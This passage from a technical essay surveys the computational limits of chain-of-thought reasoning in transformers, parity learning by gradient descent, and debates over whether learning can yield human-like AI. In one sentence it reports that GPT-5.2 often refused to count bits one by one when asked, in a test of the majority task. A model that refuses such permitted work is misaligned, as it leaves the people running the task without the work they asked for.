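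In 2002, Schmidhuber built the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) on this principle. It solves a series of tasks and permanently stores each program that works. On a new task, it spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on fresh programs. Programs of either kind can call stored programs, copy and edit them, or change the probabilities of later instructions.

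His test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with n disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short program can generate them all. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of the largest, handling each smaller stack in the same way.

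In a week on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier series of tasks, writing n 1s followed by n 2s for n up to 30. OOPS solved these in about a third of a day, and two to three days later it had a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The program begins with three instructions that raise the probabilities of instructions from the earlier solution. The table gives the probability of the Hanoi program under different conditions, both directly and in bits.

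| Starting point | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| General language, without the easier tasks | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 44 |
| General language, after the easier tasks | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 33 |
| Only the seven instructions the program needs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 |

The easier tasks saved 11 bits, which Schmidhuber estimates made the search about 1,000 times faster. A specialised language chosen with hindsight would have saved 24 bits, so experience provided less than half of that saving. Schmidhuber also helped the search by selecting the easier tasks, representing the pegs conveniently, and raising the initial probabilities of some useful instructions. OOPS does not generate its own easier tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task would alone.

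The difficulty of a new task for OOPS depends on the number of bits it adds to what OOPS has already stored. Schmidhuber estimates that a version with the mass of the sun, computing at the physical limit, might take less than a minute to find a 200-bit addition that runs for 10²⁰ steps. A 300-bit addition would remain out of reach for centuries. The solver can therefore find long programs only if it can build them from small additions.

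### Information as speed

Achille and Soatto apply this reasoning to language models, whose *chain of thought* is the intermediate text they write before an answer. They treat it as a path h that takes T(h) steps and that the model produces with probability ν(h). Guessing can make a path shorter without saving any work. If a solver has to find n unknown bits, it can guess k of them and try all 2^(n−k) combinations of the rest, but the guess is right with probability only 2^(−k). Achille and Soatto therefore measure the time for a solution as

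τ(h) = T(h) / ν(h),

which is 2ⁿ in this example however many bits the solver guesses. A search that divides its time sensibly among unfinished paths finds the solution within about 2τ(h) steps. Sampling one complete answer after another can take far longer, since a single path may run on without end.

The number of bits needed to specify the path is ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h). Training on data D reduces this number to ℓ(h | D). The path itself takes the same number of steps as before, so

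log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D).

The right-hand side is the information that the data and the solution share, as measured by the model. Each shared bit halves the search time. The table shows this for a path of 1,000 steps with an initial probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, on the billion-step machine.

| Situation | Bits left to guess | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 13 days |
| After training on data that share 30 bits | 10 | 1 millisecond |
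| With a further 10-bit hint in the prompt | 0 | 1 microsecond |

The proof takes one line because the definition of τ already connects time with probability. The equation therefore explains little about how models learn, but it gives learning and search a common unit. It leaves out a second way to gain speed, which is to find a shorter path.

To estimate the best possible speed-up, Achille and Soatto replace the model's measure of information with Kolmogorov complexity K, or shortest program length. They then ask how much past data could ever help. Suppose a process q generates the training examples and the new task independently. The examples can help only by revealing something about q, and there are at most K(q) bits to reveal, so

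log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(q),

up to small terms. If a 50-bit program describes q, no amount of data makes the search more than about 10¹⁵ times faster. Once a solver knows q, it has to find whatever else is special about the new solution by searching.

Learning therefore gives the largest speedup when the source of the data is complex. If a simplicity prior generated the tasks, experience would be almost useless, because that prior has a very short description. The speedup is measured against a solver that already prefers short programs, so this does not mean that simple problems take long to solve.

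Human text seems to come from a very complex source. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information shared by two neighbouring passages of n tokens (words or parts of words) grows in proportion to n^β, where β is about 0.8 for natural language. Assuming a generalised version of this law, Achille and Soatto calculate that solutions of 10,000 tokens require only about 100,000 tokens of training data. They concede that this is a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, partly because a real learner has to see a fact several times before recognising that the fact is useful.

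Since K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate the K(q) limit for real data. The limit also applies to an ideal solver that extracts every useful bit, and real training may extract far fewer. Achille and Soatto's results cover only tasks with a verifier, not those in which the system must also learn what counts as a good answer.

Achille and Soatto's last main result is that a model with unlimited computing does not need to learn. If training rewards only correct answers and does not penalize time, universal search achieves a perfect score without using the data. In the example above, a solver with 13 days needs no training, but a solver limited to one second must get about 20 bits from past data. They predict that as models and their time budgets grow, the information they need to store will first rise and then fall, though they support this with a schematic curve rather than measurements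 of trained models. They recommend judging a system by its success per unit of computing, because accuracy alone does not show whether a solver has learned a good method or has tried a very large number of bad ones.

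## Language models solving problems step by step

A language model generates text one token at a time, and the number of tokens it can write before answering limits which problems it can solve. This limit comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models.

A transformer converts each input token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then updates each list. After one trip through the layers, called a *pass*, the model outputs one new token. Each layer updates all positions at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work but no layers. The longest sequence of dependent operations in a pass is therefore the same length for every input.

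Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, n times. The ball's position after the tenth swap depends on its position after the ninth. A language model can combine some swaps in parallel in a single pass, but nobody knows of a fixed number of layers that is enough for every n, and most theorists believe none exists. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. It adds each token to its input before the next pass, so each pass only has to apply one swap to one position.

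*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) places this example in a wider class. Without a chain of thought, transformers can solve only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve. If standard conjectures hold, such transformers cannot simulate every finite-state machine (the cups are one) or decide whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points.

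Some problems with long inputs don't need extra tokens. A Turing machine has to read all n bits of an input to decide whether they are all 1. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, point out that a transformer can do this in one pass, with a single attention head that looks for a 0.

### What a longer chain can compute

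Merrill and Sabharwal proved two translations between tokens and ordinary computing steps:

- If a Turing machine solves a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer solves it with on the order of t(n) tokens.
- If a transformer solves a problem with r(n) tokens, a Turing machine can simulate it in about r(n)² + n² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

For the first translation, each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current location, the model has to add up all the recorded moves and find the latest token that wrote there. But attention produces averages instead of sums, so location 7 might appear as 7/100 at one point in the text and as 7/200 at another. The construction rescales these fractions so that equal locations match exactly.

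The squared terms in the second translation also come from attention, which compares each new token with all earlier ones. Processing n + r tokens therefore takes about (n + r)²/2 comparisons.

The table shows what follows for chains of different lengths. The limits in the first two rows assume standard conjectures.

| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solve problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits | Cannot follow every finite-state machine |
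| About log n | No concrete problem known where these tokens help | Cannot decide whether every one-way network has a given route |
| About n | Follow every finite-state machine | Nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| A fixed power of n | Solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm | No other problems |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought can be arbitrarily long. Language models that use a chain of thought therefore face the same boundary between polynomial and exponential time as every other computer. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that no NP-hard problem can be solved with a chain of polynomial length unless P equals NP.

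These results apply to idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Working step by step can also take many tokens. A model that wrote one token for each operation of Gaussian elimination would need about a million tokens to solve 100 parity equations.

### More tokens solve more problems

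*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves a counterpart of the classical time hierarchy theorem for tokens. Let r(n) be a token budget of at least n that meets some mild regularity conditions, and let ε be any positive number. Then transformers with on the order of r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with on the order of r(n) tokens. For instance, transformers can solve some yes/no problem with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. Using a larger model doesn't remove the limit if the model's size stays the same as n grows.

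The classical proof runs a program on its own text and reverses its answer. This requires a machine that can simulate any other machine from a description, and Le and colleagues see no clean way to make one transformer simulate another in this way. They instead use the two translations between transformers and Turing machines. A Turing machine needs at most about r³ steps to simulate a transformer generating r tokens, which is a generous bound. By the classical theorem, some problems take more than r³ steps but no more than r⁹, and a transformer can solve those with r⁹ tokens. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with r⁹ tokens than with r.

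A technique called *padding* narrows the gap between r and r⁹. Let r(n) = n, and suppose for contradiction that any problem transformers can solve with n² tokens, they can also solve with n tokens. Take any problem that some transformer solves with n³ tokens.

1. Add m^1.5 asterisks to each input of length m. The padded input has a length N of about m^1.5.
2. The answer is the same as before, and m³ equals N². Relative to its new length, the padded problem takes only about N² tokens.
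3. By the assumption, some transformer S solves the padded problem with about N tokens.
4. A model can now solve the original problem by writing the asterisks itself, as the first part of its chain of thought, and then acting as S. Both parts take on the order of m^1.5 tokens, which is less than m².

Transformers can therefore solve with n² tokens any problem they can solve with n³, and by the assumption they can also solve it with n. Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ tokens, and then to n⁹. But transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ tokens than with n, so the assumption was false. A smaller ε takes more repetitions. The technical work is constructing a transformer that imitates another one while ignoring the asterisks.

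The theorem implies that no single polynomial budget, such as n² tokens, is enough for every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. Like its classical counterpart, it does not identify a useful problem that needs the extra tokens. Le and colleagues leave open whether the theorem also holds for budgets below n.

### Minimum chains for particular problems

The translation into Turing-machine steps gives almost no useful minimum token count for familiar problems. If a pass takes about n² steps, a problem that requires t(n) steps needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues note that for problems such as finding routes, nobody has proved a step count high enough to make this bound useful. Two groups have instead proved minimums by limiting how much information the model can take in when it produces a token.

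Amiri and colleagues assume *hard attention*, in which each attention head looks only at the single position that matches best. One problem they study is parity, which means determining whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious chain of thought gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, using n tokens. They prove that every chain of thought for parity needs a number of tokens at least proportional to n.

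The proof fixes some of the input bits to values that the attention heads attend to. Everything the model computes at a position then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, for some constant c. If the chain is much shorter than n, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer. Most bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must get some inputs wrong. The argument doesn't apply to checking whether all bits are 1, because fixing a single bit to 0 determines the answer.

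By the same method, they proved that finding the median of n numbers, or the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers, takes a number of tokens at least proportional to n. For multiplication, the method taught in school takes about n² tokens, while a chain based on the Fourier transform takes about n log n. For 1,000 binary digits, that is a million tokens compared with about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. A specialised algorithm can therefore save tokens as well as computing steps.

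The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. A chain consisting only of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length n to solve parity under hard attention.

Tomlinson and colleagues use a different restriction. They cut the text at an arbitrary point and allow only a fixed amount of information to cross from the left part to the right for each new token. This consists of a short summary and a few individual tokens. Under this restriction, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three problems:

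- *Majority*: does a string of bits contain more 1s than 0s?
- *Triplet matching*: does a list contain two numbers that, added to the last number in the list, give a multiple of m?
- *Reachability*: does a network of one-way links have a route from one given point to another?

For each problem, one can construct two inputs with different answers that look identical to the model at every step of a short chain. Some other problems that are too hard for one pass need fewer tokens than these. For example, if each entry in a list points to another entry, following k pointers takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

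Both sets of minimums depend on assumptions about attention. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, attention can average all the bits exactly, so one pass is enough to compute majority by checking whether the average exceeds ½. The proofs alone don't show which model better describes real systems.

### Measured token use

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on their three problems. They used six sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 instances per size, half with the answer "yes". With GPT-5.2's reasoning switched off or Gemini's reasoning budget set to the minimum, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as the instances grew.

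With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on all three problems, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to instance size. Gemini also improved, but it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at size 101 on majority and triplet matching, or more than 80 per item, and its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75% at the larger sizes. Both models did well without reasoning on simpler tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, and with reasoning on, their token use on these tasks did not grow with input size. This pattern fits the theory that a single pass can combine only a limited amount of information.

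In a further test, GPT-5.2 had to reason in its visible answer, with its internal reasoning switched off and instructions to use exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect even at size 101, so its internal reasoning had used more tokens than necessary. If the linear minimum applies to GPT-5.2, 200 words will also be too few at some larger size. On majority, the model often refused to count the bits one by one or went straight to a wrong total, so the test reveals little about that problem. The test excluded Gemini because its internal reasoning cannot be fully disabled.

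Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested weaker models on a wider range of problem sizes in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They used five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The tasks were adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets are correctly nested, finding the parity of n bits, and looking up one item in a list of n. The value of n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 instances of each task at each size.

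They modelled the probability of a correct answer as

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the accuracy for very small instances, and p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches as n grows. The decay scale ν is the value of n at which about 37% of the difference between p₀ and p∞ remains, so a smaller ν means accuracy falls faster. Among correct answers, output length grew in proportion to n^α. The table shows results at the recommended setting for how randomly the model picks tokens. For each task, it uses the version of the fit that better predicted withheld data.

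| Task | ν, smallest model | ν, largest model | α across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 363 | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Lookup | 75 | 679 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brackets | 27 | 34 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Parity | 25 | 103 | 0.45 to 0.70 |

For addition, doubling the parameter count multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models could handle larger instances, but with diminishing returns. For brackets and parity, the evidence for any improvement in ν is weak, and some of the estimated ranges include no improvement. Larger models also did not write systematically shorter solutions.

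If the model had the same small chance of a mistake on every item, its accuracy would fall exponentially as the number of items grew. A decay scale of 363 would correspond to roughly one mistake per 363 numbers, although Laber and colleagues did not test whether mistakes arise this way. GPT-5.2's accuracy may decay similarly, but on a much longer scale. If its decay scale ν were 10,000, its accuracy at size 101 would still be about 99%, and Tomlinson and colleagues would hardly have detected the fall in their tests.

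All the values of α are below 1, so output length grew more slowly than instance size. This is consistent with the linear minimums, because the chains were far longer than those minimums require. The largest model used about 9,000 tokens to add roughly 120 numbers, or about 75 tokens per number. Output can therefore grow more slowly than n over a large range of sizes before it reaches a minimum of, say, one token per number. The DeepSeek models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their values of ν do not show what current systems can do.

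### Does a limit on one pass limit the whole answer?

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models cannot correctly carry out tasks above a certain complexity. The argument starts from the number of operations in one pass, which is about N² · d for an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers for each token. This number doesn't depend on the task described in the input. For example, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens.

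They conclude from the time hierarchy theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n < N that takes n³ steps or more, any language model or agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second agent could not reliably check the answer, because checking it would often take as many steps as the task itself.

The argument has some merit for single passes, and the experiments with reasoning switched off are consistent with it. But for a task of n³ steps, the limit applies only to very long prompts. Since N is larger than n, n³ can exceed N² · d only if n is larger than d, and d is in the thousands for current models.

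A more serious problem is that the argument compares the whole task with the computation done in one pass. An answer of r tokens takes r passes, and the model can divide the work among them. By Merrill and Sabharwal's first translation, some transformer can carry out any computation of n³ Turing-machine steps by writing on the order of n³ tokens. The theorem is therefore false for systems that can write as many tokens as they need. It also doesn't apply to an agent that hands the calculation to an ordinary program, because the program's steps happen outside the model's passes.

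Sikka and Sikka address the objection that reasoning models escape the limit. They "intuitively" doubt this for two reasons and leave a rigorous analysis for later. One reason is that each reasoning step is still a single pass and may itself be too complex for that pass. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction breaks any computation into steps simple enough for one pass.

Their other reason, that token budgets are too small for many complex tasks, is sound. With 100,000 tokens and one token per step, a model could complete a task of n³ steps up to n = 46 and one of 2ⁿ steps up to n = 16. But a larger budget or a better algorithm raises these limits. Le and colleagues prove a correct version of the claim, that every fixed polynomial budget leaves some solvable problems out of reach.

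In several examples, Sikka and Sikka also confuse the number of steps one algorithm takes with the minimum the problem requires. They cite the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices, although faster methods exist. They also say that checking that a 20-city tour is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ other tours, if the checker may not use bounds or shortcuts. The task is far easier without that restriction, as Concorde's proofs for much larger instances show.

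### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that reasoning models fail on complex problems. In its best-known test, the team asked models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that Schmidhuber's solver learned. Accuracy was high with a few disks but fell to zero as more were added, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle.

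No solver can write out all 2^N − 1 moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N disks in polynomial time, because the list is exponentially long. But a solver can use the short procedure to work out the next move without listing the rest. A model can therefore be able to use the procedure and still fail to produce a complete list.

A small error rate can make the failure look sudden. If a model gets each move right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.999^(2^N − 1).

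| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Accuracy falls from 77% to 2% with four more disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. This cannot fully explain Apple's results, because near the point of failure the models also began to write fewer reasoning tokens, despite having plenty of their token budget left.

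In a published comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that the test measured the models' output limits instead of their reasoning. An early version assumed that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, which would put even eight disks over the budget. A later version corrected this, because the number of tokens is proportional to the number of moves. At ten tokens per move, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and Apple's budget of 64,000 is enough for twelve. Output limits can therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles but not those at eight to ten disks. Two of the comment's other points are stronger. Some instances of Apple's river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and models could write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks when Lawsen asked for that instead of the moves themselves.

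A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supports parts of both positions. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in stages, so limits on output length mattered much less, but models still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

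Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a newer model, on tasks that require many dependent steps. It was nearly perfect on reachability in networks of up to 101 points, where it has to keep track of which points it has already visited. But the work in these tasks grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and the answer is a single "yes" or "no", so the results do not show how many Tower of Hanoi moves GPT-5.2 could list without an error.

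## Whether training can find the specialised algorithm

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for any polynomial-time algorithm, there are weights that let a transformer carry it out step by step, but training still has to find them. Developers train networks by *gradient descent*. They measure the network's error on a batch of examples, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works best when learning only part of an algorithm already reduces the error.

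In the parity problem, each example is a random string of n bits, labelled 1 if the bits at the same k hidden positions include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Parity is a standard test case because knowing only some of the positions doesn't help predict the label. A learner that knows all of them can label any string by adding k bits, so the rule is a specialised algorithm that takes very few steps. The hard part is finding the positions. With n = 100, there are 161,700 possible sets of three positions and about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten.

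A few dozen examples are enough to identify a small hidden set. A wrong set predicts each label correctly with probability ½, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong set of three positions still fits is below 0.02%. Gaussian elimination can find the set quickly by treating each example as an equation. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. For strings of length three, the string 110 with label 1 gives s₁ ⊕ s₂ = 1, and 111 with label 0 gives s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 0. Adding the two gives s₃ = 1. Slightly more than n examples almost always determine the whole set, and elimination then takes about n³ steps, whatever k is. For n = 100, a machine running a billion steps per second would finish in about a millisecond, but it would need almost five hours just to list the sets of ten positions.

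### Learning from averages

Elimination combines individual examples exactly, whereas gradient descent uses an average over a batch. Michael Kearns's *statistical-query model* describes learners that receive only averages. Such a learner can query, for example, the proportion of examples in which bit 7 equals the label, and the answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance τ.

Suppose the hidden set is {2, 5, 9}. The guess {2, 5, 7} predicts the label correctly whenever bits 7 and 9 are equal, which is half the time. The guess {20, 50, 70} is also right half the time. The first guess has two of the three positions right, but its accuracy doesn't show this, so testing guesses in this way is a black-box search.

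Cleverer questions don't help much. If answers to a question lie between −1 and 1, the squares of the amounts by which each possible hidden set moves the average answer add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² of the sets can move the average by more than the tolerance τ, and the learner may receive the same reply for all the others. With τ = 0.1, a question separates at most 100 sets from the rest, and finding a set of ten positions among 100 can take about 1.7 × 10¹¹ questions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a general lower bound on the order of nᵏ questions for finding k positions among n when the tolerance is constant.

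A learner that asks for more precise averages needs more examples, because an average over m random examples is typically off by about 1/√m. With m examples per question, each question can single out at most about m sets, so the number of questions times the number of examples per question still has to be roughly the number of candidate sets.

Averages have the advantage of tolerating wrong labels. In elimination, a wrong label spoils every sum that includes it. If 10% of labels are wrong and n is 1,000, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Researchers believe that with even a small proportion of wrong labels, every method needs a number of steps that grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. If they are right, the specialised algorithm needs far fewer steps than other methods only when the labels are all correct.

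### What gradient descent does in practice

Barak and colleagues tested how close real training comes to the limit. They trained fifteen types of small network on clean data, with n equal to 10, 20 or 30 and k equal to 2, 3 or 4. For at least one of four step sizes, every type reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings in at least a fifth of its 25 trials. Training took fewer than 100,000 updates, and the number stayed below a constant times n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. Simplified transformers also succeeded, but only with larger batches.

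The networks' error stayed near 50% for most of the training and then suddenly fell to zero. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly different for the positions in the hidden set. This difference is too small to affect accuracy at first, but it accumulates over many updates. Random guessing is an unlikely explanation because it would sometimes succeed almost at once, and they saw no such early success in a million trials. For two-layer networks, they prove that a number of updates independent of n is enough if each update averages over a batch whose size is a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The computation still grows with n, but through the size of the batches instead of the number of updates, as the argument about precision would suggest.

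Training thus found the rule that labels strings in few steps, but it didn't find anything like elimination as a way to look for the rule. The experiments are too small to show how much extra computation this requires. At n = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 candidate sets to search, while elimination takes on the order of n³, or 27,000, steps. On larger instances the number of updates grew faster than the fitted power of n, so "near the limit" fairly describes only the small ones.

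Later theory makes the setup a less likely explanation for the failure to learn parity. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many updates to learn parity from a finite set of examples that contain only strings and final labels.

These limits apply to how gradient descent puts a rule into a network's weights. A trained model that reads individual examples in its prompt can add them together as any other program can, if it has enough tokens, so the limits don't apply to it.

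### Training on the intermediate steps

The difficulty largely disappears if the examples include the intermediate steps. For the hidden set {2, 5, 9}, each example could come with three labels: bit 2, then the parity of bits 2 and 5, then the parity of all three. The first label equals one of the 100 bits, and the second equals the first label combined with one of the remaining 99. A learner can therefore test one position at a time, because the correct one gives that step's label in every example. For ten positions there are 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 candidates to test instead of 1.7 × 10¹³. In the units of universal search, one search for 44 bits becomes ten searches for fewer than 7 bits each.

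*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), by Noam Wies and colleagues, proves this for gradient descent. The hidden set contains half of the d input bits. With the intermediate labels, a simple network that processes its input in sequence reaches any desired error rate after a number of updates polynomial in d. With only the final labels, its error almost certainly stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential in d. The intermediate labels help because each depends on only a few inputs, such as a previous result and a new bit, whereas the final label depends on d/2 of the input bits.

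Kim and Suzuki prove an even sharper contrast for a one-layer transformer. If training rewards correct intermediate parities and uses *teacher forcing*, the model can learn parity in a single update. Teacher forcing means giving the model the correct earlier results at each step, even if it would have produced wrong ones. Without teacher forcing, a mistake in the first step can make all the later steps meaningless. Kim and Suzuki show that the model can still learn efficiently if training includes extra data that let it check its intermediate steps. Their experiments support the theory, but a one-layer transformer trained on parity is very different from a language model trained on text.

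In both theorems, only someone who already knows the hidden set can write the intermediate labels. The labels therefore save the learner from having to rediscover a known rule. This is useful for many human skills, because people have already found the methods and written out worked examples. For a problem that nobody has solved, the learner would have to find useful steps itself.

### A network built to imitate another learner

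Gradient descent can escape the limit on averages in one rather artificial way. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a polynomial-size network can also learn it by gradient descent in polynomial time. Elimination learns parity efficiently from clean data, so such a network can learn it too.

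One can design the network and its starting weights so that training itself runs the other algorithm. Each update uses a single example, so the network can record that example in its weights and process it later. For parity, the network could store the equations and then add them together. If each update instead averages over a large batch and includes a little noise, the individual equations are lost. Abbe and Sandon prove that in this case no choice of starting weights lets the network learn parities efficiently.

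Ordinary training starts from random weights, which contain nothing like a stored program for elimination. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, some networks trained on one example at a time, yet the number of updates they needed was still in line with the limit on averages. So although the universality theorem shows that gradient descent has no absolute barrier here, the designer has to supply the specialised learner. The designer could avoid choosing a learner by building in a universal search over all of them, but that search has an enormous constant factor.

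### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

Parity is one artificial problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved something far more ambitious, that no tractable method can obtain human-like intelligence by learning from data. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

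They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any present or future learning method. The data are pairs of a situation s, described in at most n bits, and a behaviour b that a person might show in it. They come from a distribution D. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than a given length K, such that

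Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 1%. The advantage ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and the method may fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem *AI-by-Learning*. They chose weak requirements to make their result stronger, since a problem that is intractable under weak requirements should also be intractable under stricter ones.

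The proof relies on another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Here, the data are n-bit strings with yes/no labels, and one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. Suppose now that some method M solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Then the following procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

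1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run M on them.
2. Test the program that M produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats 50%, and "chance" otherwise.

All of this takes polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so M cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the error is in the first step. A method M for AI-by-Learning only has to work on human behaviour, but the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, so there is no reason to expect M to work on them. The proof works only if D is allowed to be any such source, but then the theorem is about learning in general rather than learning human behaviour.

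Guerzhoy shows why this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these images is intractable, though networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-hard, even though some formulas, such as those with at most two conditions per clause, are easy.

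I find no way around this objection within the original proof, and the usual defence of idealised models doesn't help.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that perfect data and a low standard for success make the engineer's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. But as Guerzhoy points out, requiring success on arbitrary data makes the engineer's task harder, and nobody has shown that it is still easier overall, as the argument requires.

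The low bar creates another problem. It applies to an average over situations, so a system that beats chance by ten percentage points in 1% of situations and guesses in the rest beats chance by 0.1 points overall. Language models surely do at least that well at continuing human text. Strictly speaking, the definition concerns what happens as n grows, so no single system can meet or miss the bar. But for the same reason, the errors of existing systems cannot confirm the theorem, although van Rooij and colleagues present them as what it predicts.

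The argument still supports a theorem about general learners. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn from every source that has a short, efficient rule. The examples may contain all the information a learner needs, unlike in the no-free-lunch result for learning, but extracting it takes too long. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known broadly similar results since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs to give an argument for it, and Guerzhoy agrees that no proof of inevitability exists.

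In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) repeats his earlier diagnosis and adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely, unless P equals NP. This does not follow, because a problem can be intractable in the worst case and still have easy instances, and evolution had to succeed only once. Guerzhoy himself uses this distinction against van Rooij and colleagues.

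A repaired proof would have to identify some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. One candidate is how people carry out complicated algorithms, such as ciphers, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People have little working memory and usually do such calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Without the written steps or the key, the learner will probably fail, but so would another person with the same data.

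## General systems that choose, call and write specialised algorithms

A general system can use Gaussian elimination to solve parity equations even if gradient descent never puts that algorithm into the network's weights. Software libraries already contain elimination, so the system only has to recognise that a problem consists of parity equations and call the library. If no library has a suitable algorithm, the system can try to write one.

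### Choosing a solver for each instance

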